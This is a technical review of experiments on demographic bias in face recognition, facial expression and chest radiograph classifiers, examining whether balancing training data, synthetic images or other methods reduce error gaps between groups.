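Developers often have to choose between a balanced training set and a larger unbalanced one. Kolla and Savadamuthu also trained their network on MS1MV3, another cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M. MS1MV3 has about four times as many images as BUPT-Balancedface and is 76% Caucasian by their figures. Training on it gave lower error rates for all four groups than training on BUPT-Balancedface. The error rate was 1.0% for Caucasians and 3.6% for Asians, compared with 3.0% and 5.6% after balanced training.

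The difference between the two groups is 2.6 points with both training sets, but the ratio is 3.7 with MS1MV3 and 1.9 with the balanced set. MS1MV3, the larger set, is therefore less fair by the ratio but not by the difference. The network may have trained on some of the people in RFW, which would make its accuracy look better than it is.

*Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* offers a newer comparison, between BUPT-Balancedface and the larger BUPT-Globalface, whose groups are roughly proportional to the world's population. The researchers trained the same ArcFace network on each and used one threshold for all groups. They tested the networks on RFW and on BFW, where they compared people of the same sex and ethnicity. A higher Gini coefficient means more unequal error rates:

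| Training set | Test set | True matches accepted | Gini, false matches | Gini, false non-matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | RFW | 74.1% | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Unbalanced | RFW | 78.5% | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| Balanced | BFW | 76.6% | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Unbalanced | BFW | 74.9% | 0.82 | 0.13 |

Training on the unbalanced set made false non-match rates more equal on both tests. It made false match rates much less equal on BFW but did not change how equal they were on RFW.

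The RFW result for false matches is very uncertain. The published coefficients for different training methods differ by multiples of about 0.06, which is consistent with about 11 false matches in total across the four groups. With so few, the coefficient would average about a third by chance even if every group had the same true rate. RFW also contains the most similar pairs of strangers within each group, while BFW pairs strangers at random, so the two tests measure different things.

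The BFW result is better evidence that balancing helps with false matches, but it comes from a single training run on each set. Training a deeper network on the same balanced data raised the same coefficient from 0.44 to 0.64. Switching from balanced to unbalanced data changed it about twice as much.

The researchers also tried a loss function that gives small groups more weight and pushes apart the most similar faces of different people within each group. On the unbalanced data, it reduced the coefficient for false matches on BFW from 0.82 to 0.66, but ordinary training on balanced data did better.

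Neto and colleagues argue that experiments such as Gwilliam and colleagues' never tested true balance, because groups with equal numbers of people can still differ in how strongly their faces resemble the labelled group. They trained more than 65 networks, removing between 3.5% and 50% of the people from the training data. Choosing whom to remove by continuous ethnicity scores produced more accurate networks with smaller gaps between groups than removing equal numbers from each group at random. The scores may have helped by balancing ancestry better, but removing low-scoring people also removes some labelling errors.

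### Hairstyle and visible skin

If balanced training doesn't close the gap between men and women, the cause may be in the photos used for testing. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reviews several experiments on this by researchers at Notre Dame and the Florida Institute of Technology. In one, published in 2021, Albiero and others measured how much of each cropped photo shows the face rather than hair, neck or background. In the mugshots, the face filled 25% to 45% of most women's photos and 45% to 70% of most men's. Women's hair more often covers the ears and sides of the face, and their faces tend to be smaller.

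The researchers then made the visible face area similar for both sexes. In every photo, they masked the areas where women's photos rarely show the face, and they paired each woman's photo with the man's photo whose visible face area overlapped most with hers. They used the same network, trained on the mostly male MS1MV2, without retraining it. Among Caucasians and African Americans, women's false non-match rate became equal to men's or slightly lower. In a set of Asian celebrity photos, where the gap had been largest, it shrank but did not close.

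The same network had almost no gap in false non-matches between women and men on the matched photos, which is strong evidence that hair and face shape cause much of the gap. The matching procedure hides parts of men's faces and selects men with less of their face showing, so it doesn't improve recognition of women. A remedy would have to make more of women's faces visible or train the network to rely less on the edges of the face.

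Women's false match rate remained higher than men's. The review attributes this to women's faces being more similar to each other, on the evidence that the network placed different women's embeddings closer together than different men's. But the embeddings depend on the network's training, so they can't show how similar the faces themselves are. A network trained mostly on men might fail to learn what distinguishes one woman from another.

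Other physical differences explained less of the gap. It did not change noticeably when the researchers compared faces above and below the median width, made the variation in face height almost equal for men and women, or paired 464 photos of each sex by width-to-height ratio.

### Facial hair

Ozturk, Wu and Bowyer (2024), in *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced*, tested whether balancing facial hair, rather than sex or race, helps. They found 5,000 men in WebFace42M who each had 12 clean-shaven photos and 12 with facial hair, so they could change the share of photos with facial hair without changing the people or the number of photos. Every training set had 60,000 photos of these men and the same 60,000 photos of women.

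They measured how well a network separates true matches from strangers with d-prime:

d′ = (average score of true matches − average score of strangers) / √( (σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2 )

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores, and a higher d′ means better separation. These are the averages over five training runs:

| Test photos | All clean-shaven training | Half and half | All facial hair training |
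|---|---|---|---|
| Black men, both clean-shaven | 5.17 | 5.18 | 5.12 |
| Black men, one with facial hair | 5.29 | 5.36 | 5.19 |
| Black men, both with facial hair | 5.75 | 6.00 | 5.91 |
| White men, both clean-shaven | 5.35 | 5.34 | 5.16 |
| White men, one with facial hair | 4.76 | 5.00 | 4.52 |
| White men, both with facial hair | 5.36 | 5.65 | 5.50 |

Balanced training helped most when only one of a white man's two photos showed facial hair, but it didn't close the gaps between types of photo pair. For Black men, the range between the best and worst types was larger after balanced training (0.82) than after clean-shaven training (0.58), because the best type improved most. The networks also did better when each man appeared both with and without facial hair than when he appeared in only one style. An equal split across the whole dataset can therefore be less useful than variety within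 each person's photos.

More data didn't remove the gaps either. With a network trained on 12 million images, d′ was 11.0 for Black men with facial hair in both photos but 8.0 for white men with facial hair in only one. It was higher for white men when both photos were clean-shaven and higher for Black men otherwise. The result of a racial comparison can therefore depend on how many men in the test set have facial hair.

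The experiment shows that balancing an attribute in the training data doesn't necessarily stop that attribute from reducing accuracy at test time. It concerns only men, so it can't explain the gap between men and women.

### Unequal shares and uneven labels in expression training

Unlike face-recognition datasets, facial-expression datasets let researchers vary each group's overall share separately from the association between group and label. In *Less can be more* (2024), Dominguez-Catena and colleagues did this with AffectNet. They first balanced men and women within every expression, then took subsets with unequal shares of men and women either overall or in one expression.

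Unequal shares of men and women in the training set had a weaker effect than the researchers expected, and networks trained without any photos of one sex still did well on that sex. An association between sex and expression label had a much stronger effect. It mostly changed the results for the expression the researchers had made imbalanced, but it also affected other expressions.

A plausible explanation is that a smile looks much the same on a man and a woman, so a network can learn to recognize it from either. But if most smiling faces in the training data are women's, a network that learns to treat a female face as evidence of a smile will misclassify some smiling men and some women with neutral expressions.

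For *Biased Heritage*, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues extended the experiment to race in 2025. They made 66 datasets, each in three random versions, and trained 198 networks. Within the experiments on sex, and within those on race, every dataset had the same number of images and the same share of each expression, so only the demographic groups changed. The researchers varied:

- a group's share of the whole dataset
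- a group's share of the "happy" images alone
- a group's shares of the "angry" and "sad" images, in opposite directions.

At the extreme of the last design, every angry face in the training data was white and no sad face was.

The networks were usually most biased when two expressions had opposite imbalances, less biased when only "happy" was unbalanced, and least biased when the overall shares were unequal. Across all the experiments, Cramér's V had a rank correlation of 0.53 to 0.70 with the seven measures of bias in the networks' predictions. For measures of unequal shares, the correlation stayed between −0.15 and 0.15.

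That second result understates the effect of unequal shares. Two of the three designs deliberately varied the association between group and label and changed the overall shares only slightly, so the shares could not explain much of the bias. In the other design, which varied the shares, one measure of unequal shares had a correlation of 0.83 with differences in how often the network recognised each group's expressions. Unequal shares therefore did bias the networks, but less than group-label association did.

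More biased data generally also made the networks less accurate. In the experiments on sex, creating an extreme association raised the error rate by up to 5%. A developer who removes such an association may therefore get fairer results without losing accuracy.

The race and sex labels came from the FairFace classifier, and the test set had only 3,488 images, so results for small racial groups are imprecise. The networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large general image collection, which may have helped them recognise expressions in groups missing from AffectNet's training images.

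## Experiments that change the make-up of chest radiograph training sets

Researchers can change the share of chest radiographs that come from each sex while keeping every disease label equally common in men and women, as they can with facial expression datasets.

### Varying the share of women

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on sets of ChestX-ray14 images that were 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% women. They chose the images so that each sex had the same number of cases of each disease. They used 20 random splits of 48,568 images each and tested every classifier on men and women separately.

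Classifiers trained on one sex had a lower AUC for the other. This also happened with two other network designs and in CheXpert, where each split had 27,147 images. When one sex made up 25% of the training images, its average AUC was still significantly lower than when it made up 50%. But balanced training worked about as well for each sex as training on that sex alone. A balanced set has half as many images of women as an all-female set of the same size, so either the images of men made up for the missing ones or more images of women no longer improved the AUC.

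Larrazabal and colleagues want regulators to recommend sex balance explicitly. Their results are a good reason to avoid extreme imbalance, but they don't show that the milder imbalance in ChestX-ray14 (43.5% female) or CheXpert (about 40%) harms women, because the experiment tested no ratio between 25% and 50% female. If the loss in performance for women grew linearly as their share fell from 50% to 25%, it would be about a quarter of the loss at 25% in ChestX-ray14 and two fifths of it in CheXpert. The true loss could be smaller, because in the face experiments of Albiero and colleagues error rates changed little until one sex was nearly or completely absent.

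The paper presents its AUC values in charts and stresses statistical significance, which is a poor guide to the size of the loss. The 20 splits also reuse many of the same images, so a test that treats the splits as independent can make even a tiny difference look significant.

### COVID-19 screening by sex and age

Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues (2022), in *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches*, described the losses in that experiment as not large and found no effect of sex in their own. They trained classifiers to tell COVID-19 from normal lungs, from other pneumonia, and from a mixture of the two. They varied the share of men among the COVID-19 patients from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Each dataset had 700 COVID-19 images, one per patient, and 700 other images, which were always split equally between men and women.

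Average accuracy over five runs stayed between 97.0% and 98.9% in all three tasks, whatever the sex ratio. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the experiment could hardly have detected the same effect. The researchers didn't report accuracy separately for men and women, so a loss for one sex could have cancelled a gain for the other. The COVID-19 images also came from one hospital group and all the others from ChestX-ray8, so a network that recognised the source of an image would score almost perfectly at any sex ratio without learning anything about the disease. Each run had about 280 test images, so the difference between 97.0% and 98.9% is about five images.

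Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues trained classifiers on one of six age bands at a time and tested them on the others. Accuracy was higher for ages close to the training band and fell for ages further away. This agrees with the losses Larrazabal and colleagues saw when they left one sex out of the training data.

Comparing the six classifiers is less informative, because their training sets differed greatly in size. To tell COVID-19 from normal lungs, the researchers had 1,496 images per class for people in their sixties and 105 for people aged 80 or over. When tested on its own age band, the classifier for people in their sixties was 98.8% accurate, and the one for people aged 80 or over was 94.3% accurate. The shortage of images could explain the difference, and so could the medical devices and old damage common on older people's X-rays.

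### Sex gaps that remain after balancing

Anatomy is one proposed cause of sex gaps in model errors. Breast tissue can leave the lungs underexposed, and *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that breast shadows make women's X-rays harder for radiologists to read too. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, tested both this explanation and the effect of the training set's make-up.

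The number of images per patient ranges from 1 to 89 in CheXpert and from 1 to 184 in ChestX-ray14. More than half of the patients with disease have over five images, so a few very sick people can dominate both training and testing. Weng and colleagues therefore kept one image per patient, choosing one with the disease label where possible. They then trained a separate classifier for each disease on sets with 0%, 50% or 100% women, using ten random splits, and tested it on equal numbers of men and women.

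The share of women in the training set affected the results, strongly for some diseases. But in many cases the classifier did better on the same sex at every ratio. For pneumothorax, it did better on men in ChestX-ray14, even when trained only on women, while in CheXpert it did better on women at every ratio. Differences in anatomy should be much the same at both hospitals, so they can't easily explain a gap that reverses between the datasets.

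The researchers also cropped off the lower two fifths of every image to remove the breasts. Accuracy fell slightly for both sexes, and the gap remained. Finally, they took pneumothorax classifiers trained on equal numbers of men and women and tested each on both collections. A large gap appeared only on ChestX-ray14, whichever collection the classifier had trained on. For this disease, the gap seems to come mostly from something in ChestX-ray14's test images or labels. The experiment doesn't identify the cause, but Weng and colleagues suggest label errors, image quality and other differences between the patients.

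AUC was considerably higher when the researchers chose a diseased image for each patient who had one than when they picked one image per patient at random. They take this as evidence that many "no finding" labels are wrong, but the selection itself could also explain the difference. If a patient with any diseased image always counts as diseased, the healthy images come only from people who never had the label. Those images are probably easier to tell apart from diseased images than X-rays of people who are recovering.

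### Rebalancing real images

A developer who can't collect more images can drop some from the larger groups or give the smaller groups more weight. Solomon and colleagues tried the first method on ChestX-ray14 and compared it with several others. One of these, mixup, trains on blends of images from different groups. Another edits each image to hide signs of the patient's age or sex. The table gives the median over 15 labels of the worse group's AUC and of the gap between the two groups:

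| Training images | Worse age group | Age gap | Worse sex | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.731 | 0.052 | 0.760 | 0.031 |
| Balanced | 0.737 | 0.049 | 0.749 | 0.030 |
| Mixup | 0.609 | 0.026 | 0.628 | 0.036 |
| Edited by a convolutional network | 0.490 | 0.019 | 0.486 | 0.022 |

Balancing the training set hardly changed the results. The classifier trained on edited images had the smallest gaps between the two groups, but it did no better than guessing for either. The balanced classifier was also trained for 75 passes through the data and the original one for 100, so training length rather than balance may explain the small differences between them.

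Other comparisons are more favourable to rebalancing. Weng and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Zhang and others in which simple balancing was among the best ways to reduce gaps between groups. Mottez and colleagues compared several methods on CheXpert, starting from average gaps of 1.6 points by sex, 4.1 by age and 8.7 by race. The gaps shrank most when they retrained only the last part of the network and used active learning, which prioritises images that are under-represented or that the classifier labels with low confidence. The reduction also held on MIMIC-CXR.

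That result doesn't isolate the effect of balance, because active learning also picks images for their difficulty. The gaps are also measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which, unlike AUC, tends to be higher for groups where the disease is more common. The prevalence of enlarged hearts and effusions differs between racial groups in CheXpert, so part of the 8.7 points may reflect prevalence.

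### Whether the gains carry over to other hospitals

The largest test of this question is in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, for which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 classifiers on MIMIC-CXR. These covered four labels and four ways of grouping patients: by age, by race, by sex, and by sex and race together. The researchers compared ordinary training with five alternatives, including:

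- resampling, which evens out how often the network sees each group
- GroupDRO, which gives more weight to the group with the largest errors
- adversarial training, which penalises the network if a second network can work out a patient's group from its internal features.

On MIMIC-CXR itself, the methods often reduced the gaps between groups. With ordinary training, the classifier's miss rate for enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Resampling reduced gaps in some cases, while GroupDRO and adversarial training could close this age gap with a similar AUC. For "no finding", however, classifiers with smaller gaps in underdiagnosis tended to have larger gaps in calibration (the correlation was −0.85 for age groups).

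Yang and colleagues then tested the classifiers on five other datasets. Classifiers with a high AUC on MIMIC-CXR usually had a high AUC on the other datasets too, but small gaps between groups carried over less reliably. For effusion by age group, the gaps on MIMIC-CXR and on the other datasets had a correlation of 0.98. For pneumothorax by sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so classifiers with smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of label and grouping, five had a negative correlation and three had a weak positive one.

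One of their examples shows that a gap can appear when a model is applied to a different dataset. A "no finding" classifier trained on CheXpert had practically equal underdiagnosis rates for men and women on that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 points for women, leaving the women's rate 3.2 points higher. Rebalancing CheXpert would not have removed this gap, because the rates there were already practically equal.

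The researchers also looked for a better way to choose a classifier before it is used outside the hospital where it was developed. On average over 42 combinations of dataset, label and demographic grouping, classifiers whose internal features contained the least information about a patient's group had smaller gaps between groups at other hospitals than classifiers chosen for having the smallest gap at the original one. Adversarial training, which removes such information, did best of the six methods. This way of choosing is useful when a developer has no outside data, but a hospital that can test a classifier on its own patients can measure the gap much more directly.

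### Adding synthetic radiographs

Image generators can enlarge a small group without removing anyone else's images. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography*, trained one called ChexGen on about 960,000 X-rays with text descriptions. Their MIMIC-CXR training set was 72.1% White, 23.5% Black and 4.4% Asian, and over 60% of the patients were 66 or older. They added synthetic images of the smaller groups until these matched the largest, and measured F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms:

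| Grouping | Worst group's F1, before | After | Gap to best group, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.338 | 0.387 | 2.5 points | 1.6 points |
| Race | 0.321 | 0.394 | 2.9 points | 1.2 points |
| Age | 0.363 | 0.419 | 2.3 points | 1.2 points |

No group's score seems to have fallen. If the gaps are in F1 points, the best group's score also rose by about 4.0 points for sex, 5.6 for race and 4.5 for age. That is most of what the worst groups gained, so the extra images seem to have helped everyone, and balance probably accounts for only the rest. The result for age supports this, because the group that scored worst was people aged 66 or over, who were already the majority and would have received no new images from balancing by age. Their F1 still rose by at least 5.6 points.

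Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, worked on a larger scale and tested the results at other hospitals. They trained an image generator, RoentGen-v2, on MIMIC-CXR reports and images, then used it to generate images of the findings in each report for every combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. This addresses both kinds of imbalance by evening out the groups' shares and giving each group roughly the same mix of diseases.

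The researchers used existing classifiers to check that each image matched the requested sex, race and age, and discarded 9.4% of the prompts after repeated mismatches, nearly all in race. The final set had 565,154 images, with about 156,000 each for White, Black and Hispanic patients but only 98,000 for Asian patients. The generator was trained on just 2,452 real images of Asian patients, so it had the most difficulty producing images for the group that most needed them. The check may also favour images that the classifiers readily assign to a group.

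Simply mixing these images with about 66,000 real ones did not raise AUC on MIMIC-CXR. It worked better to train on the synthetic images first and then on the real ones. This raised AUC from 0.772 to 0.798 on MIMIC-CXR and by 0.03 to 0.07 on four other collections. The table compares this method with training on real images alone. Each gap is between the best and worst of eight groups:

| Test set and groups | AUC gap, real only | AUC gap, synthetic first | Underdiagnosis gap, real only | Underdiagnosis gap, synthetic first |
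|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, sex and race | 0.149 | 0.149 | 26.0 points | 21.0 points |
| CheXpert, sex and race | 0.051 | 0.038 | 12.3 points | 9.9 points |
| MIMIC-CXR, sex and age | 0.110 | 0.104 | 61.4 points | 51.9 points |
| CheXpert, sex and age | 0.114 | 0.085 | 43.4 points | 34.6 points |
| ChestX-ray14, sex and age | 0.210 | 0.168 | 34.9 points | 26.9 points |
| PadChest, sex and age | 0.295 | 0.315 | 60.3 points | 49.0 points |

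AUC rose for every group except Asian women in MIMIC-CXR, for whom it did not change significantly. The underdiagnosis gap shrank in all six comparisons, including the four at other hospitals, which is better than Yang and colleagues' results would suggest. But the before-and-after 95% confidence intervals overlap in four of the six, and the gaps are still very large. For age, classifiers trained only on synthetic images had the smallest underdiagnosis gaps but a lower AUC on MIMIC-CXR.

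Moroianu and colleagues did not train a classifier on an equally large synthetic set with the original demographic mix, so the gains could come from the additional images, the two-stage training or the demographic balance.

Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, tested the effect of balancing a training set, though with chest CT scans rather than radiographs. They trained classifiers to detect COVID-19, first on synthetic images and then on real ones. One synthetic set matched the make-up of the real data, and the other had equal numbers of images for every combination of sex, age band and diagnosis. Classifiers trained first on the balanced set scored about 0.12 higher on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions, although the balanced set had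 40,000 images and the matched set had 58,499.

The benefit was largest for the lowest-scoring of the ten groups defined by sex and age. Its score was 0.17 after training on all 58,499 real images, and 0.52 after training on the balanced synthetic images and 585 real ones. However, the generator had learned from 62,829 other real images, so this method still needs real data.

The experiment is stronger evidence that balancing helps than the two radiograph experiments, but it doesn't show which kind of balance helped. The balanced set had equal numbers of healthy and infected patients in every group, so it changed the diagnoses as well as the demographics. Age may also not have been balanced as intended, because a separate classifier assigned the intended age band to only 33% to 37% of the synthetic images tested. Random guessing among the five bands would give 20%.

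## Why equal numbers do not always give equal error rates

Leaving a group out of the training data usually raises the model's error rate on that group, but error rates often remain unequal even when every group has an equal share of the data. Both can be true if adding images of a group removes only some of the model's errors on it.

### Group size and the errors that data cannot remove

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, describe a group's error with a scaling law, a formula that relates error to the amount of training data:

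error ≈ σ² n_g^(−p) + τ² n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group, n is the total from all groups, and the other symbols are constants that researchers estimate by training many models. Adding examples from any group shrinks the term with n, since much of what a network learns from one group's images also applies to another's, but only examples from the group itself shrink the term with n_g. The floor, δ, is the error that would remain with unlimited data, for example because some images are too blurred or some labels are wrong.

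Equal numbers leave a gap if the floors differ. Suppose a developer has 10,000 training images from groups A and B, with σ² = 4, τ² = 1 and p = q = 0.5 for both groups. The floor is 2% for A and 5% for B. With 5,000 images from each group, A's error is 4/√5,000 + 1/√10,000 + 0.02, or 8.7%, and B's is 11.7%. The table compares this with other choices:

| Training images | Share from A | Error, A | Error, B | Gap |
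|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 8.7% | 11.7% | 3.0 points |
| 10,000 | 27% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 2.7% | 5.7% | 3.0 points |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 0 |

With equal numbers of images from A and B, the gap between their error rates equals the difference between their floors, however large the dataset is. With 10,000 images, the gap closes when only 27% come from A, mostly because A's error rises by 2.0 points, while B's falls by 1.0. With a million images, the developer would have to cut A's share to 1.4% to close the gap, which would double A's error and lower B's by only 0.2 points. Fixing whatever causes B's higher floor would lower B's error without raising A's.

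Rolf and colleagues also derive the shares that give the lowest average error across a population, if p is the same for every group:

group's share of the training data ∝ (its share of the population × σ²)^(1/(p+1))

The formula does not include the floors, because changing each group's share of the images does not affect them. In the example with 10,000 images, if A and B each make up half of the population, equal numbers give the lowest average error, 10.2%, compared with 10.7% at the point where the gap closes. If a group makes up 10% of the population and has the same σ as everyone else, and p is 0.5, average error is lowest when the group supplies 19% of the images, which is more than its share of the population but less than an equal share.

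Rolf and colleagues fitted the law to five datasets, including photos of skin lesions, book reviews and census records, but none contained faces or chest X-rays. The fitted curves followed the overall trends, but some of the constants were very uncertain. The estimated floor was 0.41 for reviews of history books and zero for reviews of fantasy books, but the fantasy floor had a standard deviation of 0.72, so the data hardly constrained it.

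The researchers also tested whether a small pilot sample could guide data collection. They used 2,500 reviews from each of the two genres to estimate the shares that would minimise the larger of the two errors, then drew a new training set with those shares. Over ten trials, the worse genre's error was lower on average than with equal shares or population shares. But a pilot of this size is a poor basis for planning a much larger dataset, because the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a new set of 5,000 reviews and from 0.002% to 82% for a set of 40,000.

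The law also cannot describe cases where extra data makes a model worse. In the skin-lesion collection, one source supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 showed benign lesions. Removing that source raised AUC from 0.890 to 0.905 on images from the other sources.

### When a network can tell groups apart

Wrong labels can create a floor, and their effect on each group depends on subgroup separability, which is how easily a network can tell from an image which group a person belongs to. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, start from a basic rule of probability:

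p(disease | image) = Σ p(disease | image, group) × p(group | image)

The prediction is an average of each group's rule, weighted by how likely the person is to belong to that group, judging from the image. If the group is clear from the image, one weight is close to 1, and the network can learn a separate rule for each group. Everyone gets the same mixture of rules if the image contains no information about the group.

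For example, suppose 60% of patients with a certain faint shadow have a disease. In group B, doctors missed a quarter of these cases, so only 45% of B's patients with the shadow have the disease label. The network flags anyone with a predicted risk above 50%:

| Can the network tell the groups apart? | B's share of images with the shadow | Predicted risk, A | Predicted risk, B | Patients flagged |
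|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | any | 60% | 45% | A only |
| No | 50% | 52.5% | 52.5% | both groups |
| No | 80% | 48% | 48% | neither group |

If the network can tell the groups apart, adding more images of B does not help, because the network only learns the incorrect 45% more precisely. If it can't tell them apart, and B supplies 80% of the images, the wrong labels harm both groups equally, so a tester who looked only for gaps between groups would miss the problem.

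To test the theory, Jones and colleagues first trained networks to predict group membership for eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. AUC ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal photos to 0.99 for sex in MIMIC-CXR. On chest X-rays, it was at least 0.92 for age, race and sex. They then relabeled 25% of the diseased patients in one group as healthy. For each combination, they trained ten disease classifiers on the altered labels and ten on the original ones, and tested all of them on the original labels.

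Accuracy did not fall significantly in any combination where the AUC for predicting the group was below 0.9. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group's accuracy fell further as separability rose, while the other group's accuracy changed little, except for men in MIMIC-CXR. These results fit the theory, but all six combinations above 0.9 are chest X-rays and all five below it are skin or retinal photos, so something else about the chest X-ray datasets, such as their size, could explain part of the pattern.

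### Predicting race from radiographs

It is surprising that neural networks can distinguish patients' race so well from chest X-rays, because radiologists normally cannot. The main evidence comes from *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), which Gichoya and others published as a journal article in 2022. The researchers trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.97 to 0.99 on three chest X-ray collections, and 0.96 to 0.98 when they tested a network on a collection it had not trained on.

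The researchers could not find a simple explanation for how the networks predicted race. Predicting race from disease labels alone gave an AUC of at most 0.61, and predicting it from body mass index gave 0.55. Dimming the brightest pixels, which hides bone density, left the AUC for Black patients at 0.94 or higher. Networks could still predict race with any one-ninth of the image blacked out, and even from filtered images that radiologists could not recognise as X-rays. Several small differences between patients could together make race easy to predict.

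Networks trained to detect disease also contain information about race. Researchers replaced the last layer of one such network and trained only the new layer to predict race. It identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. This does not show that the original network used race to make diagnoses, although the researchers found the result highly concerning. Suppose a network describes each image with two numbers, one that rises with fluid around the lungs and one that differs between Black and White patients. If its last layer gives the second number a weight of zero, that number has no effect on the diagnosis, but a new last layer could still use it to predict race perfectly.

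To show that a network uses race, researchers have to change the race-related information and see whether the diagnosis changes. Kim and colleagues came close to this when they deleted part of that information, and the gaps between groups barely changed.

Glocker and colleagues found only indirect evidence that encoded demographic information causes performance gaps in a chest X-ray foundation model. They took the three directions in which the model's features varied most, which mainly capture disease, and compared the sexes and racial groups along each. Ten of the twelve comparisons showed a significant difference, against four of twelve for an ordinary network. The foundation model also had larger performance gaps, but two networks are too few to show that the encoded information caused them. The researchers note that such differences in features are not necessarily harmful.

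Some developers try to remove information about demographic groups from a network's features. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) shows that if the test data have the same distribution as the training data, removing information the network would have used also removes information that helps to predict the labels. The proof assumes an ideal network with unlimited data. Removal can still help if an association in the training data disappears at another hospital. This may be why Yang and colleagues found that the classifiers that encoded the least about patients' groups had smaller gaps at other hospitals.

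### Which differences rebalancing can repair

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, distinguish three causes of bias in medical image datasets. Rebalancing does not work equally well for all of them:

| What differs between groups | Example | Can rebalancing repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| How often the disease occurs in the data (prevalence) | unequal access to skin clinics distorts how common a disease appears in each racial group | often, if developers even out the share of diseased cases in each group |
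| How the disease looks (presentation) | doctors in one region send patients for ultrasound at a later stage of disease | only partly, because the images themselves differ |
| Which label the same disease gets (annotation) | software reads English radiology reports more accurately than Spanish ones | no, someone has to correct the labels |

Even when groups differ in disease prevalence, rebalancing is appropriate only if the difference comes from how the hospital collected the data. Alzheimer's disease, for example, really is more common in older people. A classifier that ignored this would give worse predictions, so developers should keep the association between age and disease.

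When a disease looks different in two groups, more images of the smaller group may help a network learn how the disease looks in that group, but they cannot help it detect a sign that the X-ray does not show. Jones and colleagues point out that a disease may be harder to predict in one group, so a gap in accuracy does not prove that the algorithm is flawed.

Researchers sometimes cannot tell from a dataset alone why error rates differ between groups. In CheXpert, for example, effusion labels are rarer among Black patients than among White patients. The Black patients may have fewer effusions, they may have smaller ones that are harder to see, or the labels may miss more of them. Evening out the label rates could help if the difference comes from how patients entered the dataset, but it would not make a small effusion visible or correct a wrong label. To choose a remedy, researchers need to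 know how the hospital selected and diagnosed its patients.

### Photo quality, similar faces and the threshold

In face recognition, the label is a person's identity, so differences in prevalence have no direct equivalent. But poor photos can limit how far the false non-match rate can fall, much as unclear X-rays can limit how far the rate of missed disease can fall. The experiments on visible face area suggest that hair and face shape cause much of the gap in false non-matches between women and men. Adding more women to the training data would not make more of their faces visible in the photos.

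False matches are more common in a group when the network gives different people in that group similar embeddings. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* reports that women's embeddings cluster more closely than men's in groups where women have the higher false match rate. The difference was large for African Americans, smaller for Caucasians and almost absent for a set of Asian celebrities. Embeddings cannot show whether the faces themselves are more alike, but some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that developers can make the embeddings of different people less similar.

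The review also describes experiments by Krishnapriya and others on whether darker skin causes false matches. They used pairs of photos showing two different African American men, and compared the pairs that scored high enough to be false matches with pairs that had average scores. For both of the networks they tested, raters found nearly the same mix of skin tones in the two sets. A second experiment, which corrected the colours for lighting, gave the same result. This is evidence against skin tone as the main cause of false matches among these men, but almost none of them had light skin, so the experiments did not directly compare dark skin with light skin.

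When all groups share one threshold, even a small remaining difference in average similarity can cause a large difference in false matches. In the earlier example with a shared threshold of 0.40, strangers in group B had seven times as many false matches as strangers in group A. If better training data halved the difference in their average similarity, group B would still have 2.8 times as many. Rebalancing can therefore make a network much better at separating the faces in a group and still leave a large gap in false matches between groups.

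### Predicting when group shares matter

Collecting images is expensive, so it helps developers to know in advance whether a group's share of the training data matters. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) predict this from the distance between two groups in a network's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes for each image. If effusions in women and men have similar representations, the network can learn to recognise effusions in both sexes from images of either.

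The researchers compare people with the same disease label, so that a difference in prevalence does not count as distance. For each number in the representation, they calculate the total variation distance between the two groups, then average the distances. They also prove a limit on how much a change in group shares can affect a group's accuracy:

change in the group's accuracy ≤ 2 × distance + change in overall accuracy

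For example, with a distance of 0.03 and a change in overall accuracy of 0.2 percentage points, the group's accuracy can change by at most 6.2 points. This limit applies when the representation stays fixed, only the last layer is retrained, and the distance is measured between complete representations. Averaging the distances for individual numbers in the representation can underestimate that distance, because two groups can look alike on every number separately and still differ in which combinations of numbers occur. The averaged distance is a useful predictor, but a limit calculated from it is not guaranteed to hold.

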